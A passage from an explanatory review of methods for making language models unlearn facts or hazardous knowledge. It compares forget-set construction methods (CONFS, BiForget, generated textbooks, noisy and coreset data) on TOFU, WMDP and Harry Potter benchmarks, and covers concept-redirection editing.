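GPT-4o then rewrites the claim as a triplet of subject ("Donald Trump"), relation ("education") and object (the rest of the claim). This object contains more than one fact, so GPT-4o splits the triplet into smaller ones, for example one for the school and one for the degree. It is instructed to restructure the claim without adding knowledge of its own.

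In the next step, reconfession, GPT-4o judges whether the object in each triplet has a further attribute worth asking about, such as the year Donald Trump received his economics degree. CONFS then asks the target model for that attribute, and the model outputs either a value or "UNKNOWN". Finally, CONFS writes the questions for the forget set, one for each plain triplet and two for each triplet with an added attribute. If the model output 1968 for the degree, one of the two questions would be "In what year did Donald Trump receive his economics degree?", paired with the answer "1968".

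Finally, CONFS checks whether the model stands by the answer. It asks the model the same question five more times, and a separate language model estimates the probability that each new answer $a_j$ contradicts the recorded answer $a$. CONFS keeps the pair if the average is below 0.7:

$$h = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(a_j \text{ contradicts } a) < 0.7$$

If three of the five answers give a different year and two give 1968, $h$ is about 0.6 and the pair stays. If four give a different year, $h$ is about 0.8 and CONFS drops the pair. The threshold is therefore fairly lenient. The whole process takes about four minutes per person on one high-end processor.

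### How CONFS compares with the original data

Kim and colleagues tested CONFS on 20 of the fictitious authors in TOFU, using a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that had learned the facts by fine-tuning. They compared the CONFS forget set with three others: the original TOFU data, which matches the fine-tuning text word for word; data from free recall, a single prompt that asks for as many question-answer pairs as possible; and data from prompts in the style of RWKU. The table gives ROUGE-L on the forget questions, where lower is better, and on the retain questions, where higher is better. Both were about 0.98 before unlearning.

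| Forget set | Pairs | Gradient ascent (forget / retain) | Gradient difference (forget / retain) | NPO (forget / retain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TOFU data | 400 | 0.542 / 0.566 | 0.518 / 0.655 | 0.519 / 0.540 |
| CONFS | 300 | 0.374 / 0.847 | 0.497 / 0.833 | 0.488 / 0.620 |
| Free recall | 392 | 0.837 / 0.784 | 0.860 / 0.882 | 0.632 / 0.460 |
| RWKU-style prompts | 4,000 | 0.592 / 0.380 | 0.578 / 0.599 | 0.606 / 0.612 |

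Among the three sets built without the original data, CONFS produced the most forgetting under every method in the table. Free recall did badly, and under gradient ascent it damaged knowledge of the authors that the model should have remembered slightly more than knowledge of those it should have forgotten. Rejection tuning, the fourth method tested, made the model refuse nearly everything whichever forget set was used, with retain scores of 0.05 or less.

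Surprisingly, unlearning with CONFS also worked better than unlearning with the original data, with more forgetting and more preservation. Better alignment with what the model has stored cannot explain this, because the model learned from the original pairs, so something else about the CONFS set must have helped.

The number of training steps is one possible explanation. Kim and colleagues used the same learning rate and a batch of 16 examples for every set, but they don't report matching the number of updates. One pass takes about 19 updates for 300 pairs, 25 for 400, and 250 for 4,000. Gradient ascent does more damage the longer it runs, so if each set received the same number of passes, CONFS had an advantage on the retain questions and the RWKU-style set had a large disadvantage.

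CONFS forgot more on ROUGE-L, even though fewer updates should also mean less forgetting. On the probability scores, it forgot less than the original data under all three methods. After gradient ascent, for example, the correct answers to the forget questions had an average probability of 0.372 with CONFS and 0.303 with the original data. Under gradient ascent and NPO, CONFS forgot somewhat less but preserved much more on this measure, as one would expect from fewer updates. Under gradient difference it also preserved less, with an average probability of 0.781 on the retain questions, compared with 0.843 for the original data.

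The form of the answers may matter too. TOFU's answers are full sentences, and its retain set is written in the same style, so lowering the probability of whole sentences about one author can spoil similar sentences about another. CONFS trains on short answers such as "Taipei". But free recall also produces short answers, and its forget set is about as large as the original, so neither size nor form explains free recall's poor results. Comparing CONFS with free recall therefore gives better evidence that a forget set's content matters than comparing CONFS with the original data does.

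The advantage of CONFS nearly disappears on real people. Kim and colleagues repeated the test on the first ten celebrities in RWKU, comparing CONFS with the benchmark's own procedure. Gradient ascent reduced the ROUGE-L score on direct questions from 0.521 to 0.060 with CONFS and to 0.065 with the RWKU set, and NPO reduced it to 0.080 with both. Only rejection tuning showed a clear difference, with a score of 0.368 for CONFS and 0.525 for the RWKU set. But CONFS also lowered the rejection-tuned model's score on neighboring knowledge from 0.523 to 0.488, while the score with the RWKU set was 0.529. A model has stored a great deal about a celebrity, so even loosely prompted text may consist mostly of stored information. Its training included only 20 question-answer pairs about each TOFU author, which leaves much more room for invented details.

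### Covering a whole subject

CONFS works on one named person or thing at a time. Xu and colleagues designed BiForget to handle whole subjects as well. For a subject such as Harry Potter, BiForget first prompts the target model to list characters and concepts, called seeds. It then inserts each seed into a set of prompt templates, including one that tells the model to explain the seed's significance within the subject in two or three sentences. GPT-5 wrote the templates, but the target model writes all the forget data. BiForget varies the randomness of the model's word choices to get different answers and discards off-topic ones. It also uses adversarial prompts.

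To decide when to stop, BiForget tracks the average distance in meaning between all pairs of the $n$ texts it has collected,

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \cos(h_i, h_j)\right)$$

where $h_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of text $i$, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Generation stops once a new batch changes $D$ by less than 0.001.

This rule saves computing time, but it can't show that all the relevant knowledge has been extracted from the model. Because $D$ averages over all pairs, each new batch has less influence than the one before. If BiForget has 4,000 texts and adds 100, only about 5% of all pairs involve a new text. Even if those pairs were 0.02 farther apart on average than the old ones, $D$ would rise by slightly less than 0.001. The search could therefore end after a batch that contained a dozen new facts about a minor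 character.

For a request about a single statement, BiForget keeps the statement and prompts the target model to rephrase it from another perspective or in another style. Given the schoolteacher's sentence "I taught at a school in Leeds", it might add "A Leeds school once employed her as a teacher". This addresses the difference in wording between her letter and the training data. BiForget does not prompt the model for other facts about her, so any fact missing from her letter is also missing from the forget set. If her letter includes a fact the model never learned, the rephrasing adds several more versions of it to the forget set.

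Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for using the target model instead of a stronger one. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the true forget data, which nobody can see, and let $q$ be the distribution of the synthetic data. If similar texts always produce similar gradients, then

$$\left\|g(q) - g_f\right\| \leq L\, W_1(q, p_f)$$

Here $g(q)$ is the average gradient on the synthetic data and $g_f$ the average gradient on the true forget data. $W_1$ measures how far the texts of one distribution must shift to turn it into the other, and the constant $L$ measures how quickly gradients change as texts change. Xu and colleagues assume that the target model's text is at least as close to $p_f$ as another model's text is, because the target model trained on the forget data and the other model may not have. They conclude that the target model's text gives a gradient at least as close to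 the true one.

The conclusion does not follow, because the inequality gives an upper bound on the error, and a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. If the bounds for the two models are 2 and 3, the actual errors could still be 1.5 and 1. The assumption is also the point in dispute, since a model trained on the forget data may have retained only part of them or may reproduce them badly.

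Their experiment on this question is suggestive at most. They had three models write about Harry Potter and measured how far each set of texts lay from the subject's keywords on a two-dimensional map of meaning. The target model's text was closest, at 14.9, followed by Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 18.0 and Qwen2.5-14B at 19.7. The Harry Potter books score 36.4 on the same measure, much farther from the subject than short summaries of them. The measure therefore probably gives better scores to text that keeps mentioning the subject by name, and it is weak evidence of what the model has stored.

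### Unlearning with BiForget's data

The unlearning results are better evidence. Xu and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy in biology fell from 71.1% to 26.5% with BiForget's data and to 28.4% with the official forget set of research papers. The model also kept more general knowledge with BiForget's data, scoring 62.7% on MMLU, compared with 59.1% with the official set and 63.8% before unlearning. BiForget's forget set was less than half the size of the official one.

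In computer security, the official data led to more forgetting than BiForget's. RMU reduced accuracy from 47.2% to 28.6% with BiForget and to 26.3% with the official set. The gap was wider with another unlearning method, ELM, which reduced accuracy to 33.9% with BiForget and 27.1% with the official set. Under ELM, the model also kept less general knowledge with BiForget, scoring 57.3% on MMLU against 61.6% with the official set. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker forgetting to the model's limited knowledge of the subject, which made its synthetic text a poorer match. They list this as a limitation of the method and suggest giving the model a few examples, which would require people to supply data again.

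On Harry Potter, the choice of forget data did not stop destructive methods from ruining the model's utility. Plain gradient ascent and NPO reduced the utility score to zero with both BiForget's text and the novels. When a KL penalty was added to gradient ascent, utility was 20.7 with BiForget and 12.0 with the novels, compared with 74.5 for a model retrained without the books. Gradient ascent with the penalty removed more knowledge when it used the novels, leaving a score of 10.1 on questions about the books, compared with 14.8 when it used BiForget.

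Rephrasing helped on TOFU, though often only a little. When Xu and colleagues removed 1% of the authors' data, forget quality rose from 0.27 to 0.33 under NPO and from 0.08 to 0.92 under OBLIVIATE, an unlearning method developed by some of the same researchers. When they removed 10%, forget quality under gradient ascent rose from 0.00 to 0.06, just over the 0.05 threshold, but utility was only 0.08. BiForget adds paraphrases to the original statements, so its forget set is larger than the official one and, as with CONFS, some of the difference could come from the amount of training.

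### Can a model report everything it has stored?

TOFU is a good test of how well CONFS recovers what a model has stored, because researchers know exactly which facts the model learned. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each CONFS pair with the 400 original pairs and count a match only if both the attribute and its value agreed. CONFS recovered 38% of the original facts (recall), and 43% of its pairs matched an original fact (precision). Free recall did far worse, with 18% recall and 9% precision, and the 4,000 RWKU-style pairs had 16% recall and 26% precision.

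These figures understate what CONFS found. A TOFU answer often combines several facts in a sentence, but CONFS splits them into separate pieces, which the strict rule does not count. In more than half of the missed cases, the CONFS set contained at least one piece, so less than a third of the original answers were missing altogether. But the pieces do not always preserve the fact. One original answer states that the author Rajeev Majumdar was born in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The closest CONFS questions are about the city where he is "located" and the country he is associated with, so the forget set never mentions his birth.

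The same model scored 0.98 on ROUGE-L when Kim and colleagues asked it the original questions. It had stored nearly all the facts and could state them when asked directly, yet it produced well under half of them in full when given only a name. This is the strongest evidence against treating what a model generates as a complete record of what it has stored. Recognizing a correct answer is also easier than producing it unprompted, as the computer security results show. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could not write good forget data on the subject, but it chose the right option 47% of the time, well above chance, so it had stored something worth removing.

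Follow-up questions, a step called reconfession, raised recall only from 34.5% to 37.5%, perhaps because each one builds on something already in the model's output. If the schoolteacher's car accident never appears in that output, CONFS has no basis for generating a question about the year it happened.

Much of what a model produces is unreliable. The consistency check removed 457 of the 757 pairs that CONFS had collected, and precision rose from 23% to 43% with no loss of recall. A stricter check, with a threshold of 0.5, raised precision to 46% but lowered recall to 35%. Such a check can also discard real secrets. Suppose the model names the schoolteacher's true employer in one answer out of five and contradicts it in the other four. CONFS would probably drop the fact, but if ten strangers each asked once, there would be an 89% chance that at least one got the right answer.

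Some knowledge, such as a song or a method for making a toxin, does not break up into triplets. Kim and colleagues limit CONFS to facts about entities and say that long narratives, procedures and knowledge that depends on context may need a different approach.

All of these methods also need a starting point, and the choice affects what the model produces. CONFS starts from a name. If the model learned about the schoolteacher from the blog post that calls her "our old chemistry teacher", her name may not bring that knowledge out, although a question about the school's chemistry teachers might. The company could still use her letter by turning each line into a direct question, discarding her answers, and putting only the model's consistent replies into the forget set, much as Xie and colleagues kept the opening lines of their outside data and threw away the rest. The questions would reach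 facts that her name alone doesn't bring out, and the replies would help to screen out facts that the model never learned. This approach would still miss any stored fact that she leaves out of her letter and the model doesn't produce.

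## The case that data on the right subject is enough

If the company can neither find the training documents nor get the model to produce everything it has stored, unlearning might still work with other text on the same subject. On this view, a forget set only has to direct the update at the parameters or hidden states that the subject depends on, and many different texts can do that without covering everything the model knows.

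Gradient ascent on one example also affects other answers whose gradients point the same way. If most texts about virology have similar gradients, a text the model never saw can replace one it was trained on. RMU depends even less on particular facts, because disrupting the model's hidden states on the forget texts should also disrupt them on similar questions.

WMDP's expert data already seem to work partly this way. Its corpora were never matched to its questions, whereas *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) and other recent work select forget examples fact by fact. *SHRED* (2026) found that 92.9% of correct answers in biology, but only 46.1% in computer security, share at least one content word of seven or more characters with the corresponding forget corpus. Many of these matches were coincidences, but the count also misses synonyms and short words, so the true overlap in computer security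 could be higher. Still, unlearning on the official corpus brings accuracy on the computer security questions close to guessing, which is hard to explain if a forget set affects only the facts it contains.

### Textbooks written to order

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, build a forget set from only the name of a subject. They prompt GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to name 10 subdomains. For each subdomain, the model writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels (elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD), for a total of 800. It then writes five textbook chapters per bullet point, or 4,000 in all. A program splits the chapters into sentences, and the 20,000 longest become the forget set. Much of this text has little to do with anything dangerous. One sample from the biosecurity textbook describes the place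 of tea in the health customs of many Asian cultures.

Zhu and colleagues tested the textbooks on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three unlearning methods: RMU; representation rerouting (RR), which turns the hidden states of forget texts away from their original direction; and ELM, which trains the model to write about the subject as a non-expert would. For each combination they tried many settings and averaged the three with the best score on

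$$U = -\tfrac{1}{2}S_f + \tfrac{1}{2}S_r$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the forget questions and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three tests of general ability. If accuracy on the forget questions falls by 50% and general ability by 4%, $U$ is 23. An operator without such test questions could not tune the settings this way, and might get worse results.

The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The filtered set is existing text on biology in general, and the keyword set is 20,000 facts that GPT-4o-mini wrote from a simple prompt about biosecurity.

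| Model and method | Before | Expert data | Textbook | Filtered | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 67.5 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 45.7 |
| Mistral, RR | 67.5 | 28.0 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Mistral, ELM | 67.5 | 32.3 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 52.2 |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0 | 27.8 | 49.2 | 56.7 | 71.2 |
| Llama, RR | 71.0 | 29.2 | 37.7 | 26.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama, ELM | 71.0 | 56.7 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

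The first row best supports the view, since sentences that no expert chose did as well as research papers. But under RMU, the same textbook left Llama's score at 49.2%, while the expert data lowered it to 27.8%. Expert data had the higher combined score in five of the six rows. The filtered set sometimes produced more forgetting than the textbook, but with a large loss in general performance. With RR on Mistral, it cut the MMLU score from 59.6% to 28.6%.

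In computer security, the textbook came closer to matching the official corpus. Under RMU, both lowered Mistral's score from 41.5% to 24.4%. Under RR, the official corpus reduced Mistral's school mathematics score from 50.2% to 3.7%, while the textbook reduced it only to 47.7%. The simple keyword set beat the textbook in two of the six combinations.

Zhu and colleagues also tried CTFTime, a set of human-written write-ups from hacking contests that other researchers had used for unlearning. Although the write-ups are about computer security, they were not a good forget set. Unlearning them with RMU on Llama reduced accuracy on the security questions to 27.0%, but also reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 75.3% to 1.8%. The write-ups work through problems step by step, which may be why accuracy on mathematics fell so far.

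For Harry Potter, the textbook did better than excerpts from the novels. RMU with the excerpts reduced Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the novels from 75.6% to 36.8%, but also reduced its mathematics score from 75.3% to 20.6%. With the textbook, accuracy on the Harry Potter questions fell to 26.2% and the mathematics score fell only to 73.3%. The textbook had the higher combined score in all six combinations, although in two of them the published table lists identical accuracies for both sets, which looks like a copying error. Novels contain a lot of ordinary dialogue and description, so training against them may disturb ordinary English, whereas a textbook repeats the names and facts that the questions cover. The multiple-choice questions don't test whether the model can still recite the novels.

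### Variety and authorship

Zhu and colleagues attribute the textbook's success partly to its variety. They removed the bullet points, audience levels and subdomains in turn and measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which rises as texts share more word sequences. With all three removed, Self-BLEU in biology rose from 0.758 to 0.930, and the average combined score fell from 17.8 to 14.2. The combined score fell from 28.1 to 21.7 for Harry Potter but hardly changed in computer security.

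The methods differ in ways the averages don't show. With RR on Llama, the simplest biology textbook left accuracy at 64.1%, compared with 37.7% for the full one. With RMU, the simplest version worked better on both models, and on Llama it reduced accuracy to 40.9%, compared with 49.2% for the full one. Variety seems to matter for some methods but not for RMU, which may need only enough text to locate the subject.

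Zhu and colleagues also had Mistral and Llama write textbooks, and used RR to unlearn biology with each. Mistral's accuracy fell to 27.2% with its own textbook, 31.8% with GPT-4o-mini's and 49.4% with Llama's. Llama's fell to 37.7% with GPT-4o-mini's, 44.7% with Mistral's and 53.1% with its own. Llama's textbook was therefore the worst for both models. Xu and colleagues, among others, prefer self-generated forget data, and object that an outside model's textbook may not match what the target model knows. If a close match were what mattered most, Llama should have gained from using its own text. The result suggests that the writer's skill matters more, at least for a broad subject. On Harry Potter, all three writers did about equally well.

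### Incomplete, rewritten and watermarked data

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, instead damaged a good forget set to see how much damage it could stand. They worked mainly with WMDP's biology papers and the model Zephyr-7B. In one version they masked 30% of the tokens at random, and in another they had the target model rewrite each text without changing its meaning. In two more, the model's rewrites also carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a developer recognize its model's output. The KGW watermark raises the scores of certain tokens at each step, while SynthID changes how the model picks among likely tokens.

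None of these changes to the text made much difference to RMU. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.9% to 32.3% after unlearning on the clean papers, and to 33.8% with masking, 31.4% with rewriting, 31.3% with KGW and 32.2% with SynthID. MMLU scores stayed within a point of the clean result. NPO reduced verbatim recall of the Harry Potter novels from 99.8 to nearly zero with every version of the text, though rewriting left utility at 50.7, compared with 57.2 for the clean text.

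Forgetting did weaken once masking exceeded about 30%. At its strongest setting, KGW produced sentences such as "Peptids is like very important for signal thing", and accuracy after RMU was 37.6%. That is still much closer to the clean result than to the original model's accuracy, so unlearning with barely grammatical text about peptides achieved most of the effect of unlearning with a research paper.

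Wang and colleagues also found that each unlearned model trained on altered text shared more than 93% of its errors with the one trained on clean text, which they take as a sign that the models had lost the same knowledge. The figure is less striking than it sounds, because two models that each miss about 68% of the questions would share about 68% of their errors by chance, and two damaged models that favored the same answer letter would share far more.

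Wang and colleagues base their explanation on salient tokens, the words that a language model identified as most relevant to biosecurity. About 89% of these tokens remained after masking, 95% after rewriting and 92% after KGW watermarking. RMU produced about as much forgetting with the salient tokens alone as with the full text. Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning depends more on the text's meaning than on its wording.

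The evidence fits the opposite conclusion at least as well. The rewritten text kept words like "anthrax" and "Ebola", and a list of such words loses most of the meaning of the original sentences. RMU may simply train the model to react to the vocabulary, as Thaker and colleagues' experiment with "SARS-CoV-2" suggested. Replacing every technical term with a plain description would help separate the two explanations.

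### Thirty articles instead of six hundred

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used less of the text without changing it. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that can be used in place of the whole. The usual "full" forget set for WMDP is already small, since RMU's designers used only the first 600 articles. Pal and colleagues drew random subsets of 10%, 5% and 1% of these, or 60, 30 and 6 articles.

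With RMU on Zephyr-7B, the full set of articles reduced biology accuracy from 64.7% to 30.5%, and the 30-article subsets reduced it to 28.0% on average. MMLU accuracy was 57.5% with the full set and 56.7% with the subsets. NPO gave similar results, and RMU worked well with only 1% of the articles.

The small subsets needed more passes, however. RMU went through the full set once, the 5% subsets 20 times and the 1% subsets 100 times, so the model processed 600 articles' worth of text in each case. The experiment shows that repeating a few articles can replace training on many, but not that unlearning needs less training.

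Pal and colleagues also tested whether it helps to choose articles that the model remembers. They used a score called Min-K% Prob,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $E$ contains the 40% of tokens in the text $x$ that the model found least likely. If even those tokens have fairly high probability, the model has probably seen the text. Training on the 5% of articles with the highest scores left biology accuracy at 30.5% under RMU, slightly worse than the random average of 28.0%. Two other selection methods also gave no consistent advantage. This is direct evidence that a match with the model's memory matters little here, although every candidate came from the same collection of biology papers and might have worked for the same reason.

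As in Wang and colleagues' study, keywords seem to explain much of the effect. Pal and colleagues had another model extract the words related to biology and disease, then trained on those words alone for 300 passes. This produced most, but not all, of the forgetting. A random 5% of the articles contains about 14% of the full set's keywords, which was evidently enough.

News articles have less in common with one another, and unlearning with subsets worked less well on them. MUSE includes a privacy score, ideally zero, for how easily an outsider can tell that particular articles were in the training data. RMU moved it from −98.7 to 1.8 with the full news set, but only to −38.9 on average with a random tenth of it. Pal and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on correlations within the forget set and might shrink greatly if the examples were independent.

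Other work points to the same limit. *RapidUn* (2025) reports that every method it tested improved as the forget set grew from 10 to 80 examples. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* compared two forget sets of 236 examples each on Qwen3.5-27B, one chosen to include supporting facts from which the model could infer the target facts. Including these facts raised the forgetting score by 0.033 to 0.167 under all five methods, but also did some damage to nearby knowledge. Both sets were the same size, so the higher scores came from the choice of facts.

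*GRACE* (2026) defines "the right subject" more exactly. It computes the average gradient of observed unwanted outputs, then picks a few training samples whose gradients, summed with positive weights, come close to that average. It selects a sample for the direction in which it would move the parameters, regardless of its topic. The method still needs a pool of candidate samples.

### A theory of partial removal

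*Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) provides a mathematical account of why part of the data might suffice. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of the unwanted data, $p_2$ that of the data to keep, and $p$ that of the training data after editing. The edit succeeds at levels $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \geq \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \leq \varepsilon$$

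A large $\alpha$ means the edited data look unlike the unwanted data, and a small $\varepsilon$ means they still look like the data to keep.

The main guarantee connects these numbers to a model's prediction loss. In the simplest case, a model learns $p$ perfectly, and its average loss on unwanted data is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_1}[-\log p(x)] = H(p_1) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p)$$

where $H(p_1)$ is the lowest loss that any model could achieve on those data. The model's loss is therefore at least $\alpha$ above the minimum on unwanted data. By the same reasoning, it is at most $\varepsilon$ above the minimum on the data to keep.

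Suppose both kinds of data are single numbers that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the unwanted ones centered on 0 and the others on 2. The divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their centers, so $\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \| p_2) = 2$. Deleting all the unwanted data leaves $p = p_2$, which gives $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. If the engineer accepts $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the center of $p$ can move to about 2.45, farther from the unwanted data, and $\alpha$ rises to about 3. For bell curves of equal width, the best possible trade-off is

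$$\alpha = \left(\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \| p_2)} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Unwanted samples that resemble the data to keep have little effect on the difference between the two, so the paper recommends first deleting the samples farthest from the center of $p_2$. When the two curves were only 0.5 apart, this method achieved half the effect of deleting all the unwanted samples by deleting 18% of them, while random deletion required 65%.

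Selective deletion had a smaller advantage over random deletion on real data. It had to remove 50% of cat pictures to halve a classifier's accuracy on them, compared with 80% for random deletion. It had to remove 85% of profane comments to halve a classifier's detection of them. These shares are far above Pal and colleagues' 5%, probably because deleting an example and retraining only removes one source of learning, whereas RMU and NPO push the model away from each example and can do so repeatedly.

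The theory therefore supports a weaker claim than "any data will do", because some examples have more influence than others and choosing them well can save work. The theory also assumes that someone has already identified the unwanted samples, which the schoolteacher's company cannot do.

### Easy tests or blunt updates

Critics can accept these results and still doubt that the knowledge has gone. The benchmark may be so easy, or the unlearning update so crude, that almost any forget set passes. Pal and colleagues raise the first possibility. The second may also apply, because their unlearned models continued biology passages with strings of symbols and broken words, whether they had trained on 600 articles, 30 articles or keywords. A model that produces gibberish whenever a pathogen is mentioned will fail a test about pathogens even if it still has the knowledge stored.

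Multiple-choice scores make this hard to detect. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 methods and found that models with the same multiple-choice score could behave very differently when writing answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) used an optimized prompt prefix to recover biology knowledge from an unlearned model. Accuracy was 53.9% when the researchers took the most probable answer letter and 26.3% when they scored the model's written text. The information still affected the letter probabilities even though it no longer appeared in the text. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) also finds that unlearning looks weaker when the test includes related facts that support the forgotten one.

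Zhu and colleagues' results show that unlearning can also suppress a lot of harmless knowledge. With RR on Llama, unlearning with the security textbook cut accuracy on MMLU's ordinary computer security questions from 77.0% to 35.0%. The official corpus, which is the better expert data, cut it to 22.7%.

The updates may be blunt, but they aren't entirely indiscriminate, because the subject of the forget set affects the result. When Zhu and colleagues ran RMU on Llama with general computer science abstracts, MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 36.8%, but accuracy on WMDP's security questions, the intended target, stayed almost unchanged at 46.7%. If a subject is hazardous, a developer may also be content to lose the whole area, including some harmless parts.

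Defenders can also point out that expert data have much the same weaknesses as substitute data. Pal and colleagues attacked their unlearned models with optimized prompts, which raised biology accuracy by 21.8 points after unlearning on the full set and by 20.7 points after unlearning on 5% of it. But although a small forget set can match a larger one when tested right after unlearning, models unlearned on small subsets recovered the lost knowledge faster in some tests of later fine-tuning, even when the new training data were school mathematics problems.

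Most of this evidence doesn't cover the schoolteacher's case. GPT-4o-mini could write a textbook about chemistry teachers in Leeds, but it would contain nothing about her unless GPT-4o-mini already knew about her. Unlearning such a textbook might damage what the target model knows about teaching or Leeds without removing what it knows about her car accident. The company could instead train the target model on many invented sentences that contain her name, in the hope that it would stop writing coherently about her. That might satisfy her, but the model would also stop giving accurate answers about anyone who shared her name, and it could still reveal the facts in response to a question that didn't use her name.

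## The case for targeting internal concepts instead of examples

Training on invented sentences about the schoolteacher, or on any other set of examples, would still miss most of the ways someone could ask about her. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) found that several standard methods lost much of their effect when a test question differed in format from the training examples. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, they therefore argue that unlearning should act on what all expressions of a piece of knowledge have in common inside the model. A sentence about Stephen King's birth and a quiz question about his novels share few words apart from his name, but both presumably activate the model's internal representation of King. If an engineer could change that representation, the wording of the question should matter much less.

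RMU already acts on hidden states, but it needs a forget set of texts to determine which of them to disrupt. Ye and colleagues try to unlearn without a forget set.

### Redirecting a concept

Rank-one Concept Redirection (ROCR) builds on earlier research into how language models recall facts. Each layer of a model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In the early layers, attention gathers information about a person at the last token of the person's name. The feed-forward parts then add facts associated with that person, and later layers use those facts to produce an answer. ROCR edits the feed-forward part so that one person's name produces another person's hidden state. In the main example, "Stephen King" produces the hidden state for Donald Trump.

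The feed-forward part first turns the hidden state into a list of activations $k$, then multiplies $k$ by a matrix $W$ and adds the result to the hidden state. ROCR changes only $W$, in three steps.

The method first runs five sentences containing King's name through the model. It then averages the activations at the last token of the name to get $k_f$, the pattern that marks King.

Next, ROCR computes the output that would turn King into Trump. If $h_f$ is the average hidden state for King after this layer, $h_t$ the one for Trump, and $v_f = Wk_f$ the present output for King, the new output should be

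$$v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f)$$

Because the layer adds its output to the hidden state, the extra $h_t - h_f$ moves King's hidden state to Trump's.

The last step changes $W$ so that $k_f$ produces $v_r$ while other activations produce the same output as before. Ye and colleagues record activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries and build a projection matrix $P$ that removes every direction those activations use. Their formula for the weight change simplifies to

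$$\Delta = \frac{(v_r - v_f)\,(Pk_f)^{\top}}{1 + s}, \qquad s = k_f^{\top} P k_f$$

The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Any activation $k_0$ made up only of the Wikipedia directions has $Pk_0 = 0$, so $\Delta k_0 = 0$ and its output stays the same. For King, the output moves a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way to $v_r$, or 90% of the way if $s = 9$. If King's activation used only directions that are common in Wikipedia text, $s$ would be zero and the edit would do nothing, so protecting more directions can weaken the redirection.

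ROCR requires no training. One edit takes 21 seconds on a single processor, compared with up to 40 minutes for the slowest baseline. The 21 seconds exclude the Wikipedia calculation, which an engineer has to do only once per model. After the edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct output *The Art of the Deal* as King's first novel and Queens, New York, as the place where his family settled when he was 11.

Ye and colleagues tested ROCR on 100 famous people, unlearning one person at a time. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigned to the correct answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer a refusal over its original answer.

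| Method | Forget, direct questions | Forget, fill-in-the-blank | Retain, direct questions | Retain, fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 46.1 | 77.5 | 58.9 | 80.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 | 39.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| NPO | 24.5 | 36.1 | 55.1 | 63.6 |
| Rejection tuning | 19.3 | 51.1 | 30.5 | 57.3 |
| DPO | 23.5 | 56.3 | 39.4 | 64.3 |
| ROCR | 13.1 | 31.3 | 56.8 | 74.5 |

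ROCR did best in every column. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, NPO lowered the fill-in-the-blank score on the forget set to 33.0%, compared with 40.5% for ROCR, but it reduced performance on the retain set much more. Forgetting with ROCR still depended on the question format. When the same facts appeared as multiple-choice questions, Llama's probability for the correct option fell only from 71.5% to 54.0%.

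The choice of replacement matters a little. Redirecting King to a more famous person generally worked better than redirecting him to an obscure one. Using random noise as the replacement worked slightly less well than using Trump, which also produced the most natural answers. But those answers sound natural because the model fluently attributes one real person's life to another. A schoolteacher who asked a company to remove facts about her might not be satisfied if its chatbot gave strangers someone else's biography under her name.

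### Targeting the prediction that reveals a fact

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, a paper dated October 30, choose a target closer to the model's output. Suppose a model answers a question with "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*". Most of this sentence is ordinary English or repeats the question, and only "Carrie" gives the fact away. Let $x$ be the question, $t_0$ the position of the first token that carries the fact, and $y_{<t_0}$ the part of the answer before it. The knowledge association is the model's distribution over possible next tokens at that point:

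$$\mathcal{K}_\theta = \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t_0})$$

Ideally, unlearning would make this distribution match a retrained reference model's. This definition of a knowledge association is narrower than ROCR's idea of a concept, because the distribution depends on the question and the preceding words. Two paraphrases of a question therefore have different knowledge associations, and changing one does not necessarily change the other.

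Their method, KARU, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers to the forget questions, and a reward for each token makes that token more or less likely in future. Starting from the KL divergence between the model and the reference, Xu, Qu and colleagues derive an ideal reward for a token $v$:

$$r^*(v) = -\log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{ref}(v)}$$

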